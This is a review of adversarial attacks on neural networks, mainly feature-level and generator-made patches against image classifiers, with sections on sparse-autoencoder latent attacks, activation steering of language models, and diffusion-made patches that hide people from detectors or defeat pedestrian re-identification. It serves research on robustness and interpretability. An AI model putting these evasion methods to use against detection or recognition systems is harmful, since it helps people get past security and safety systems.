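# Adversarial attacks built from interpretable features

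## Adversarial examples, internal features and dictionaries

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine learning model's input or internal state that makes the model produce a wrong output. The best-known attacks target image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. These attacks add a faint pattern across all the pixels that looks like noise to a person when viewed on its own. Attacks on language models often swap or append tokens, the word fragments these models read, and the result can be gibberish.

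A feature-level attack changes features that a person can name, for example by adding a striped object to the corner of a photograph or strengthening a language model's internal signal for "legal text". In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) applied such attacks to classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and proposed them as a debugging tool as much as a threat. In one of their examples, pasting a traffic light into a picture of a bee makes the classifier label it a fly, a flaw that someone could check for or try to fix.

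Research on attacks built from interpretable features raises two questions: whether they transfer to other models better than pixel and token attacks do, and whether people can learn more from them about what is wrong with the model.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who also gave the problem its standard form. Take a classifier $f$, an image $x$ (a list of $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1) and a wrong label $l$ that the attacker wants. Then look for the smallest change $r$ that produces it:

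$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the ordinary length of $r$, and the last condition keeps the result a valid picture. The exact answer is too hard to compute for a neural network, so they used a numerical optimiser that trades the size of $r$ against the classifier's loss, which falls as the classifier gives label $l$ more probability. They turned randomly chosen photographs into near-identical ones that AlexNet, an influential early image network, labelled as ostriches.

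Many later attacks instead fix a budget, the most that the input may change, and do as much damage as they can within it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed with simple arithmetic why a tiny budget can be enough. Consider a linear unit, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products, $w\cdot x$. A change $\eta$ to the input changes the total by $w\cdot\eta$. If no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the total grows most when every value changes by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The total then grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is now the number of pixel values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. Suppose $n$ is 150,528 (a colour image 224 pixels on a side, with three values per pixel), $m$ is 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 0.007. The total grows by about 10.5,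 although each pixel value changes by less than one percent of its range.

For a deep network the gradient takes the place of the weights:

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

where $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights and $y$ the correct label. This is the fast gradient sign method, and it takes a single step.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes a logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under a fast gradient sign attack, which could change each pixel by at most $\epsilon=0.25$. For this model, the attack makes the most damaging change possible within that limit, and the attack pattern shows the signs of the model's weights. The pattern therefore holds a good deal of information about the model, but a person looking at it still cannot see what it has to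 do with 3s and 7s.

Adversarial perturbations that look like noise can contain recognisable shapes hidden in them. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the perturbations obtained from several networks for the same image can make these shapes visible, a frog in one case.

### Kinds of attack, and what the attacker can see

The ostrich attack is targeted, meaning the attacker chose the wrong answer in advance. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong answer counts as success.

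It is also specific to one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked instead for one perturbation $v$ that works on most images at once. Writing $\hat k(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to $x$, they required

$$\|v\|_p\le\xi \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{P}_x\big(\hat k(x+v)\neq\hat k(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

with $\xi$ as the budget and $1-\delta$ as the share of images to fool. They allowed each pixel to move by at most 10, on a scale where the brightest pixel of an average image is near 250. Across six networks, the perturbations changed the label of 78% to 94% of images that had played no part in the search. An attack that works on any input of one class, every bee picture for instance, is class-universal.

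A patch attack confines the change to a small region and lets the pixels there take any value, so its budget is an area. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, searched for the patch

$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log\Pr(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

where $A$ pastes patch $p$ into image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of scale, and $\hat y$ is the target class. The average over images makes the patch universal. The average over places and transformations makes it work wherever it lands, even as a printed sticker: on a table with a banana, the sticker turned a 97% confident "banana" into a 99% confident "toaster". As a control they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which did far worse. The patch was evidently not succeeding just by looking like a toaster.

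An attack transfers when it works on a model that the attacker did not use to make it. The universal perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for the VGG-19 network fooled that network on 78% of images, and five other networks on 54% to 74%. These figures count any change of label as a success. The standard is stricter for a targeted attack, which transfers only if the second model makes the specific mistake the attacker chose.

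How much transfer matters depends on the attacker's access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the model, from black-box attacks, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Computing the gradient in the formulas above requires the weights. An attacker without them can estimate how to change the input by querying the model, and recent methods often need fewer than a thousand queries. The attacker can also build the attack on a substitute model whose weights they have and hope that it transfers. Transfer is also useful for diagnosis, because a fault that several separately trained models share probably comes from something they have in common, such as their data, rather than from an accident of one training run.

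### Features as directions

A network computes a series of vectors between input and output. The vector at a given layer is the activation, $h$. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, and a common working hypothesis holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes an activation that contains several features as a sum, $x_1W_1+x_2W_2+\dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly it is present. The paper acknowledges that "feature" is hard to define. Defining it as any function of the input would include arbitrary combinations such as "cat plus car", and limiting it to what humans understand would exclude anything a model has found that people have not. The paper settles on a loose definition, a property that a sufficiently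 large network would reliably devote a neuron to. Attacks described in terms that a person can name use the features people understand, which may not be all the features a model has.

A model uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually orthogonal directions, but exponentially many that are nearly orthogonal. In a toy network, Elhage and colleagues found five features arranged in two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that, in the same kind of network, feature directions can be orthogonal if the represented features don't outnumber the dimensions, but must overlap if they do. Overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. A network can tolerate this when features are sparse, with few present at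 any one time. Interference may also be one source of adversarial examples, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues.

### Sparse autoencoders

Because of superposition, single neurons often respond to unrelated things, and a researcher who wants the feature directions has to find them some other way. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. That list is the dictionary. The baseline version in Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, has two steps:

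$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h-b)+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b$$

The encoder turns the activation $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. Each entry $z_i$ is the value of one latent. The decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat h$. Training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises nonzero entries of $z$, so that most latents stay at zero on any given input.

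The reconstruction is $\hat h=b+z_1d_1+z_2d_2+\dots$, where $d_i$, column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, is the direction of latent $i$. Training code often rescales these columns to length one, as in *Llama Scope* (2024). Otherwise, training could lower the sparsity penalty by shrinking $z_i$ and lengthening $d_i$ to compensate, without making the SAE any sparser. With the length fixed, $z_i$ gives the full magnitude of latent $i$'s contribution to the reconstruction.

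Each latent therefore has two vectors. Its row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ governs when it activates, and $d_i$ governs what it contributes. The two vectors can point in different directions, and attacks differ in which one they use.

Gao and colleagues prefer a variant, TopK, that keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. An attacker can therefore turn off a latent without lowering its own entry, by raising enough other entries above it.

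The same team trained one of these dictionaries on GPT-4 with 16 million latents, of which 7% were dead, meaning that they had stopped activating. When the team replaced $h$ with the reconstruction $\hat h$, GPT-4's language modelling loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. So the dictionary misses a real part of what the model uses, and attacks on its latents can't identify that part.

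An attack on the "legal text" latent can be described accurately only if that label is correct, so the labels need checking as well. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic scoring method gave a high score to the explanation that the feature fires on every "stop", which is wrong most of the time. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that a latent can correlate with a concept without encoding it, for example because the two share a background, and proposes testing with pairs of inputs that differ in exactly one attribute. Even that may not be enough. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026), a study of a model for brain-wave recordings, found that latents' apparent preference for one kind of edit shrank substantially after a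 control for the size of the edits.

### Three attacks that work through features

In the formulas below, $G$ is an image generator, a network that turns an internal state $u$ (the generator latent) into a picture.

| Attack | Formula | What the attacker leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Generator-made object | $x'=A(x,\,G(u+\delta))$, with $\delta$ chosen to make the model output the target class | The model, and most of the picture |
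| Latent-targeting attack | Choose $x'$ to maximise or minimise $z_i(x')$, subject to $d(x,x')\le\epsilon$ | The model, and most of the input |
| Activation edit (steering) | $h'=h+\alpha d_i$ | The input |

The generator attack closely resembles the toaster patch. Casper and colleagues average over images, places and transformations, as Brown's team did, and add a term that discourages fine-grained patterns. The main change is that they adjust the generator's latent instead of adjusting pixels freely. Because the generator has learned to produce images of things, its output tends to have describable parts. The attack doesn't use the attacked model's own dictionary or need an SAE, but it belongs with the other two because its unit of change is a describable feature. The copy/paste attack goes further and inserts a natural photograph of an ordinary object, with no optimised pixels.

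A latent-targeting attack aims to change the model's internal representations. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, apply it to text, where the distance $d$ counts token insertions, deletions and replacements, and they allow only one such edit. The attack succeeds if $z_i$ changes from zero to a positive value or the reverse. They also attack whole sets of latents, and score the result by how many of the most active latents two inputs share. The "wrong output" here is the SAE's latent activations. The model's own answer may not change, in which case the attack has exposed a fault in the SAE and perhaps none in the model. Attacks can also have internal targets other than SAE latents. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose attacking rules that connect named concepts, such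 as "red and octagonal implies stop sign".

Activation edits require control over the running model. Adding $\alpha d_i$ to the activation $h$, with positive $\alpha$, adds the feature, while $h-z_id_i$ removes the latent's contribution. There may be no input that would produce the edited activation, so a failure under steering is weaker evidence about failures that users could encounter. The edit also affects other features, so a description such as "the researcher turned up legal text" is true but incomplete. If $w_j$ is row $j$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, adding $\alpha d_i$ shifts the signal to latent $j$ by $\alpha\,w_j\cdot d_i$. With more working latents than dimensions, the products $w_j\cdot d_i$ cannot be zero for every pair of different latents.

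There is also reason to expect an activation edit to transfer poorly to a second model. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider two networks that compute the same function, but the activations of one are a rotated copy of the other's. Any change to the input harms both equally. A vector added to the first network's activations generally points the wrong way when copied unchanged into the second. They define a transfer ratio as the harm to the second network divided by the harm to the first. This ratio is 1 for the input change, and for the best activation edit it is the cosine of an angle determined by the rotation. An attacker could use the label "legal text" to find a direction in the second model's own dictionary and steer along it, but this would be a new attack that requires access to the second model.

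### What would count as an answer

Testing whether feature-level attacks transfer better than pixel or token attacks requires building both kinds on the same models with the same budget, then trying them on models that neither attack has used. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) gives an example of a fair protocol for pixel attacks. It uses 5,000 images that every victim model classifies correctly when clean, and it limits the change to any pixel to 8/255.

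The perturbation budget can determine which attack performs best. *BlackboxBench* (2023) found that attacks using "meaningful" noise, which makes an image look less like its true class, need a larger budget than other attacks to keep their advantage. Feature-level attacks may share this weakness, since an object takes up space in the image. Comparisons should therefore match a generator-made patch with a pixel patch of the same area, and a one-token change with another one-token change. Activation edits have no pixel budget, so the nearest equivalent is to compare them with a different vector of the same length.

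An attack's diagnostic value is how far it lets someone describe a fault, predict new failures from it, or repair it. Of the four tests for this, the easiest to pass is whether a person can describe the attack. Casper and colleagues could see coloured circles in a patch that made a classifier label bees as flies, but they noted that the circles might be incidental and a hidden pattern might be causing the error. The description should therefore also predict new failures. Their traffic light was such a prediction, and a hidden optimised pattern is unlikely to explain that failure because nobody had optimised the photograph.

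A person can still guess correctly by luck, or report only their correct guesses. To address this, researchers train a trojan into a model, so that a specific trigger causes a specific wrong output, and then test whether people who see only the attack's results can identify the trigger. Because the researchers know the trigger, they can score the answers.

The remaining test is whether the attack helps someone fix the model. The common method is adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the training data. Pixel attacks already do well on this test. Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to cut a digit classifier's error under their own attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, without needing to understand the perturbations. Feature-level attacks have an advantage here only where they help fix failures that training on pixel noise leaves in place.

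## Image patches made with a generator

Casper and colleagues modeled their attack on the eyespots of the ringlet butterfly, which are easy to describe and stun different kinds of predators against different backgrounds. They thought that if an attack on an image classifier were also easy to describe and effective under many conditions, people might learn something from it about the classifier that holds for more than one picture.

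Other researchers had already made adversarial images by adjusting a generator's latent, mostly to attack small classifiers for simple datasets such as handwritten digits or faces. Casper and colleagues scaled the idea up to ImageNet. They usually attacked ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and assumed white-box access to it.

### From a generator latent to a patch

The generator was BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The discriminator learns to tell generated pictures from photographs, and the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as photographs. In BigGAN, each block of layers outputs an array of numbers that the next block takes as input. The attack adds a learned change $\delta$ to the output of one block, and the remaining blocks turn the altered array into a picture. Slight changes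 to BigGAN's inputs improved the results further.

A generated feature can be put into a picture in three ways. In a patch attack, the generator makes a small square picture that covers one sixteenth of a photograph. A region attack starts from a whole BigGAN picture. Learned values replace a square of positions in the generator latent, across all channels, and the later blocks blend the change into the scene. A generalized patch is a cut-out from a region attack. To make one, Casper and colleagues subtracted the original picture from the attacked one, blurred the difference, and kept the 10% of pixels that had changed most. The cut-out can have any outline and go anywhere on any photograph. Region attacks and generalized patches were allowed one eighth of the picture's area, but the square patches generally worked best.

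The change $\delta$ comes from minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{targ}}\big)+L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $C$ is the classifier under attack, and $A(x,\delta,t,l)$ is source image $x$ with the feature inserted at location $l$ after transformation $t$. The cross-entropy $L_{\text{x-ent}}$ is low when the classifier gives the target class $y_{\text{targ}}$ a high probability. At each step the optimiser draws source images, transformations and locations at random, computes this loss, and backpropagates it through the classifier, the insertion and the generator to update $\delta$. For patches the transformations were colour changes, blur, noise, rotation and shifts of perspective. As with the toaster patch, $\delta$ has to work for any image, transformation and location drawn, though a region attack keeps its location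 fixed. If the source images are all bees, the attack is class-universal.

### The disguise terms

A patch could make the classifier answer "pufferfish" by looking like a pufferfish, which would be no surprise to anyone. Casper and colleagues therefore wanted patches that look like something, but not like the target. They called these attacks disguised. The purpose was to show people which realistic features cause mistakes, and fooling the people was not the main goal. The second part of the loss handles this:

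$$L_{\text{reg}}(a)=\lambda_1 TV(a)+\lambda_2 L_{\text{real}}(D(q))+\lambda_3 H(C'(q))-\lambda_4 L_{\text{x-ent}}(C'(q),\,y_{\text{targ}})$$

Here $q$ is the patch on its own, taken out of the attacked picture $a$ and resized, and the $\lambda$s are weights.

The total variation $TV$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so penalising it discourages fine-grained patterns. All the attacks use this term, whether or not the patch is disguised. The other three terms create the disguise. The discriminator term $L_{\text{real}}$ is low when BigGAN's discriminator $D$ classifies the patch as a real picture. The entropy $H$ is low when an auxiliary classifier $C'$ puts most of its probability on one class, so minimising it encourages the patch to look like one kind of object. The optimisation determines which kind, such as an owl or a crane. The last term has a minus sign, so the loss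 falls as $C'$ gives the target class less probability.

The patches were easier to interpret when $C'$ was an adversarially trained classifier. This makes sense, since an optimiser can get an ordinary classifier to label a patch "owl" with the same sort of noise that fools the victim, without making the patch look like an owl to people.

The disguises sometimes failed. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" clearly shows a crane, and ResNet50 classifies it as a crane when it fills the whole picture. But the patch's colours and patterning also look a little like a pufferfish. Casper and colleagues suspect that the crane's finer details fade when the patch is shrunk to the size used in the attack, so the pufferfish colouring dominates. Checking the disguise on the enlarged patch can't detect this effect.

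### Seven versions compared

Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the patch attack to find out which parts matter. One used the generator and all three disguise terms. Four others each left out one part: the generator, the discriminator term, the entropy term or the cross-entropy term. The sixth kept the generator but dropped all three terms, and the seventh dropped the generator too, which leaves the pixel patch method that Brown's team used for the toaster sticker. Everything else stayed the same, so even the pixel patches started as generated pictures, which gave some of them a slight resemblance to real objects.

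For each version, they made universal patches with random target classes until 250 passed a disguise check, which required that ResNet50 not classify the patch alone as the target class. They scored each patch by the average probability ResNet50 gave the target class over 100 source images.

The pixel patches were the least effective of the seven versions and had the third-lowest rate of passing the disguise check. Among some of the other versions, stronger attacks were less well disguised. Casper and colleagues used a second classifier's confidence in whatever the patch was disguised as as a rough substitute for human judgement of realism. By this measure, which used Inception-v3, the full version and the one without the discriminator did best, so the discriminator term may not add much.

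Two baselines used no optimisation. Natural photographs of the target class, shrunk to patch size, produced a mean target confidence of 0.0024, and crops from the middle of such photographs produced 0.0018. A classifier that spread its probability evenly over a thousand classes would give 0.001. A small picture of the real object therefore has little effect on the classifier, as Brown's team had found with a toaster.

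The pixel patches' poor performance is surprising. Any picture that BigGAN can draw is also a possible arrangement of pixels, so the best pixel patch must fool the classifier at least as well as the best generated one. The comparison measures how good a patch the optimiser finds under these particular settings. The generator seems to have made the search easier, perhaps because it ties neighbouring pixels together into shapes that survive blurring and rotation. The disguise check may also have hurt the pixel method, since it rejects every patch that ResNet50 recognises as the target, and those could well be among the strongest. Neither point makes the result wrong, but it comes from one optimiser attacking one known network, so it doesn't settle which kind of patch transfers better.

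### On paper, and on a network the attacker has not seen

For a physical test, Casper and colleagues made 100 more patches with the full method and printed the 10 with the highest mean confidence. They photographed each one beside nine objects: a backpack, a banana, a bath towel, a lemon, a pair of jeans, a spatula, sunglasses, toilet tissue and a toaster. ResNet50 had labelled all nine correctly without a patch. Over the 90 photographs, the mean target confidence was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318. On average, the patches lost less than half of their strength when printed and photographed.

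The standard deviation is larger than the mean, and the quantity can't go below zero, so the results must have varied widely. Some photographs fooled the network thoroughly, and many must have barely affected its output. The 90 results aren't independent, because each patch and each object appears many times. The patches were also the best tenth of the batch. On their code page, Casper and colleagues warn that the attacks vary in success and advise users to run several trials.

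Averaging over simulated rotations and lighting makes a patch more robust, but *AdvScene* (2026) points out that this improves how patches are made, not how they are evaluated. Any finite set of photographs covers only a few of the possible viewpoints, distances and lighting conditions. *AdvScene* instead reconstructs a real scene on a computer and tests one fixed patch in it while varying the viewing conditions in a controlled way. The 90 photographs show that the printed attack can work, but they are weak evidence of how often it would.

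To test transfer, Casper and colleagues optimised patches and generalized patches against an ensemble of networks (AlexNet, VGG19, Inception-v3, DenseNet121, a vision transformer and two adversarially trained ResNet50s), then tried them on an ordinary ResNet50 outside the ensemble. Many failed, but a "sizable fraction" reached a mean target confidence above 0.1. The paper shows the best 5 of 64 for each kind.

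A confidence of 0.1 is about a hundred times what a uniform guess across the classes would give, but it is often too low to change the network's answer. The ensemble also included two networks closely related to the held-out one, with the same architecture but different training. The test shows that some of these attacks transfer, which one would also expect of pixel patches. Because it included no pixel patch, it can't show which kind transfers better. That comparison needs the wider evidence on transfer.

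### Testing an explanation by exploiting it

An earlier version of the paper, *One Thing to Fool them All* (2021), opens with a patch that shows an owl. ResNet50 classifies the patch alone as "great grey owl" with 81% confidence, and correctly classifies a pair of jeans with 98% confidence. It classifies the jeans as "loggerhead turtle" with 93% confidence when the printed owl is beside them.

This attack is easy to describe, but it's hard to believe that the description explains why it works, since nothing about owls and denim suggests turtles. The patch could contain a faint turtle-like pattern that people overlook but the network detects. If so, "owl plus jeans makes turtle" would be true of this printed patch but not of owls in general. Casper and colleagues raise the same worry about their own attacks, asking whether these work because of their interpretable qualities or because of "hidden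 motifs".

It is easy to come up with an interpretation of a network, because people see patterns in almost anything. If the interpretation is right, though, a person should be able to use it to fool the network in a way that nobody has tried yet. The researchers test this by replacing the generated patch with a natural photograph of something similar to what a person sees in it. If the network still makes the predicted mistake, any hidden pattern in the generated patch wasn't necessary.

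In the paper's main worked example, Casper and colleagues optimised patches, without the disguise terms, to make the network classify pictures of bees as "fly". The patches contained coloured circles. They guessed that bee features combined with colourful balls produce the label "fly", so they used a traffic light, a natural object with coloured circles. In their first example, ResNet50 gives a clean picture 55% for "bee". With a traffic light pasted in, it gives 97% for "fly".

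This striking result leaves open whether the coloured circles caused the mistake. The classifier was already unsure of this bee, and a fly is one of the likelier things to confuse it with, so any change to the image might have produced that answer. A photograph of a traffic light also contains other features, such as a dark rectangular housing. To isolate the effect of the circles, one would want to paste in coloured balls without a housing, a traffic light with its lamps covered, and a few unrelated objects of the same size.

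Selection is a bigger problem. For each copy/paste attack, Casper and colleagues had 50 images of the source class, and they display the 6 in which the pasted object raised the target confidence most. The before-and-after averages in the paper are for those 6. They also allowed themselves to try up to 10 natural patches for each attack. (They exempted one case from that limit, described below.)

The averages cover only the best 6 of 50 images, so they overstate the attack's typical effect and can't be read as a success rate. Even if pasting in an object only raised or lowered the fly confidence at random, with changes that followed a bell curve, the best 6 of 50 would average about 1.6 standard deviations above the overall mean. Trying several objects and keeping the best would widen the gap further. Six successes in 50 is a rate of 12%, but the averages would be much the same whether the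 other 44 bees were classified as flies or as bees.

A handful of selected cases is enough to support the weaker claim that natural objects a person chose after looking at the patches can cause these particular mistakes. Testing whether the explanation predicts the network's behaviour on new images of bees requires the results for all 50 and a comparison with objects picked at random. Casper and colleagues call their evaluation a proof of concept and ask for more rigorous ones. They later automated the search for natural patches and worked on a benchmark in which people try to find planted trojans.

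### What the patches add to other ways of looking

There is some evidence that the attack finds things a simpler method would miss. That older method shows what a network associates with a class such as "fly" by starting from noise and optimising a whole picture, called a class impression, to maximise the network's "fly" output. Casper and colleagues made class impressions for the same pairs of classes and found limited evidence of anything like a traffic light in the fly pictures. In a second copy/paste attack, a blue object makes the network classify an Indian elephant as an African one, but the class impressions of African elephants were no bluer than those of Indian elephants.

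Casper and colleagues' explanation is that a class impression shows what is typical of a fly, while the patch shows what has to be added to a picture of a bee to make the network label it a fly. When two classes share most of their features, the typical features of one reveal little about how they differ. A further experiment supports this, because patches that turn traffic lights into "fly" looked different from those that turn bees into "fly", and the traffic-light patches suggested a bee as the natural object to paste. (The researchers don't insist that a picture with both a traffic light and a bee is adversarial when the network calls it a fly, and they exempted this case from the ten-patch limit.) The comparison with class impressions is weaker than it could be, because the same people made the attacks, knew which objects had worked, and judged by eye whether the class impressions hinted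 at those objects.

The patches also revealed associations that don't depend on a source class. Attacks aimed at "barbershop" produce the stripes of a barber's pole, a sensible association for a network to learn. Attacks aimed at "bikini" produce a particular type of skin, an unreasonable association that Casper and colleagues consider a socially harmful bias. They say that class impressions could also have revealed these associations.

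### Training on the attacks

A network can learn to resist these attacks. Casper and colleagues took five pairs of similar classes, such as lion and tiger or frying pan and wok, and reduced the task to telling the two apart. For each pair, they built sets of 1,024 images, split evenly between the classes and between clean and attacked images, so that the presence of an attack did not reveal the class. They built these sets for patch, region, and channel attacks. Channel attacks change some of the generator latent's channels across the whole image and mostly alter its textures.

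Training raised accuracy by 42 percentage points on average. The average gain was 60 points for patches, 32 for region attacks and 33 for channel attacks. Individual gains ranged from 13 points (alligators and crocodiles under the channel attack) to 69 (scuba divers and snorkels under the patch attack). A gain of 69 points means accuracy started at 31% or lower. Guessing between two classes would give 50%, and a successful attack pushes accuracy below that.

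Two-class tasks are much easier than the thousand-class problem the patches came from, and a network that only has to separate lions from tigers may have simple ways to ignore a patch. More importantly, the experiment had no comparison group of networks trained on pixel attacks, so it can't show whether training on feature-level attacks repairs failures that training on pixel attacks leaves behind. Copy/paste attacks are the obvious candidates for such failures, but Casper and colleagues did not check whether the retrained networks still mistook a bee with a traffic light for a fly.

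### What has replaced BigGAN

Casper and colleagues expected the quality of the generator to limit these attacks. Requiring several properties at once, such as being universal, robust and disguised, already made the attacks weaker and slower to produce, and more of the results had to be discarded as failures. Generators have improved a great deal since. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) still makes patches with a GAN, but much of the work from 2025 and 2026 uses diffusion models instead. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes the same change in attacks that alter the whole picture.

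A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and generates a new one by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, called the generator latent, which a decoder then expands into pixels. An attacker can change the latent at several points. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, describe attacks on object detectors, which find the objects in a scene and draw boxes around them. One attack adjusts the latent under random transformations so that the patch still works when printed, another perturbs the latent's frequencies at the last denoising step, and a third changes only the part inside a mask. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) skips the denoising and optimises the latent directly, relying on the decoder to keep the changes smooth and coherent.

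In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) give reasons for switching from GANs to diffusion models. Disturbing a GAN partway through generation often spoils the picture, and there is little theory on how to do it. Diffusion models make better pictures, and their mathematics allows steering at each step. But the researchers also found that diffusion models can still produce hidden patterns. When an ordinary classifier's gradient steers the denoising, the result can be a natural-looking picture that differs from the unsteered one by only a faint perturbation. This is a pixel attack inside a generated image, so describing what the image shows does not explain the classifier's mistake.

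To fix this, they average the classifier's scores over several transformed copies of the picture before taking the gradient, which cancels much of the pixel-level signal. That wasn't enough on its own, so they also steer the diffusion model with a prompt that names both the true class and the target class. The finished pictures contain visible parts of the target, which makes the cause of the error easier to see. But a bit of banana in the picture is a less surprising explanation for the answer "banana" than a traffic light is for "fly".

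For patches, the newer generators have improved appearance more clearly than strength. *BadPatch* (Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2024) uses Stable Diffusion to make T-shirt designs that hide people from detectors. The method starts from a reference picture, runs the diffusion process halfway backwards to find a matching generator latent, and changes the latent within a limit so that the design still resembles the original. The table below uses the paper's results to compare three patches optimised against the same detector, YOLOv4-tiny. Its last column averages the paper's figures for the ten other detectors tested.

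| Patch | Success on YOLOv4-tiny | Average on ten other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Reference picture, no optimisation | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| GAN patch | 78.9% | 36.3% |
| Diffusion patch (Wang and colleagues) | 79.1% | 38.1% |
| Pixel patch designed for transfer | 56.8% | 44.1% |

Diffusion and GAN patches perform almost equally well, but the diffusion patch needed a second round of optimisation to get there. Its success rate was 75.5% after one round, and the second round made the design noticeably less like its description. The pixel patch is the weakest of the three on the detector it was built for but has the best average on the others. Most of that lead comes from three detectors, and it does worse than both natural-looking patches on several others. Its makers also designed it to transfer to other detectors, while the natural-looking patches were not designed for this.

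Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, found a much larger gap. They attacked a system that recognises the same pedestrian across different cameras, and measured its mean average precision, which falls when the system fails to retrieve the right person. They trained one network to produce unconstrained patches and another to produce a change to a diffusion model's generator latent. They kept the diffusion model frozen so that its output stayed natural.

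On the system Claudel and colleagues had trained against, the unconstrained patch cut the score from 90% to 0.4%, and the natural-looking patch cut it to 5%. On a second system with a different architecture, the unconstrained patch cut the score from 72% to 0.4%, while the natural-looking patch left it at 43% and a random patch left it at 68%. They attribute the natural-looking patch's weaker effect on the second system to the constraint, because a patch that has to look natural can contain less of whatever carries over to other networks.

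This result conflicts with the seven-way comparison of 2021, where the generator helped. The two experiments differ in most respects, including the task, the generator, and the aim (a chosen wrong class in one, any failure to match in the other), so it would be rash to attribute the conflict to a single cause. Together with the detector results, though, they cast doubt on the claim that a patch transfers better just because it looks like something recognizable.

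They also have a different purpose. Wang's team and Claudel's want patches to look natural so that bystanders won't notice them, and a T-shirt design can do that even if it works through patterns that nobody can see. Neither team tested people's interpretation of a patch by pasting in an ordinary picture. The closest thing to such a test is the unoptimised reference picture in the table, and its low scores suggest that most of the effect comes from what the optimiser added to the design rather than from the design itself.

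*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) is closer in spirit to the work of 2021. It alters a photograph so that the classifier assigns it to a different class, and a person can then compare the two versions to see what made the difference. The method first finds the part of the picture that matters most to the decision, then restricts the adversarial gradient to that part and uses a diffusion model to keep the result realistic. It works on ordinary classifiers without the help of an adversarially trained one, which Casper's team needed for its disguises. Because an adversarial gradient still drives the edit, a person's account of what changed would need to be checked with natural photographs, as was done for the coloured circles.

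## Ordinary objects that fool a classifier when pasted in

A copy/paste attack uses a natural photograph, so it avoids the main doubt about generated patches. But choosing which photograph to paste is difficult. Few people would guess that a baseball can make a classifier mistake a whale for a shark, and trying every object on every pair of classes would take far too long. The first researchers to make these attacks got their ideas by studying what the model's neurons respond to.

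### A baseball, an igloo and a military vehicle

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, mapped what an ImageNet classifier called InceptionV1 represents at a given layer. The network computes a separate activation vector for each small region of a picture. They ran a million training photographs through it and kept one vector from each. They used an algorithm to lay the vectors out on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and divided the map into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the vectors and used optimisation to draw a picture that would produce that average. The result, an activation atlas, is a sheet of small pictures that resemble fur, water, lettering and so on.

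They also estimated how much each cell supports each class. For an activation $h$ and a class $c$, the estimate is

$$h\cdot\nabla_h\,\mathrm{logit}_c$$

where the logit is the network's raw score for the class. A neuron counts for a lot if it is very active and the score rises quickly with its activation.

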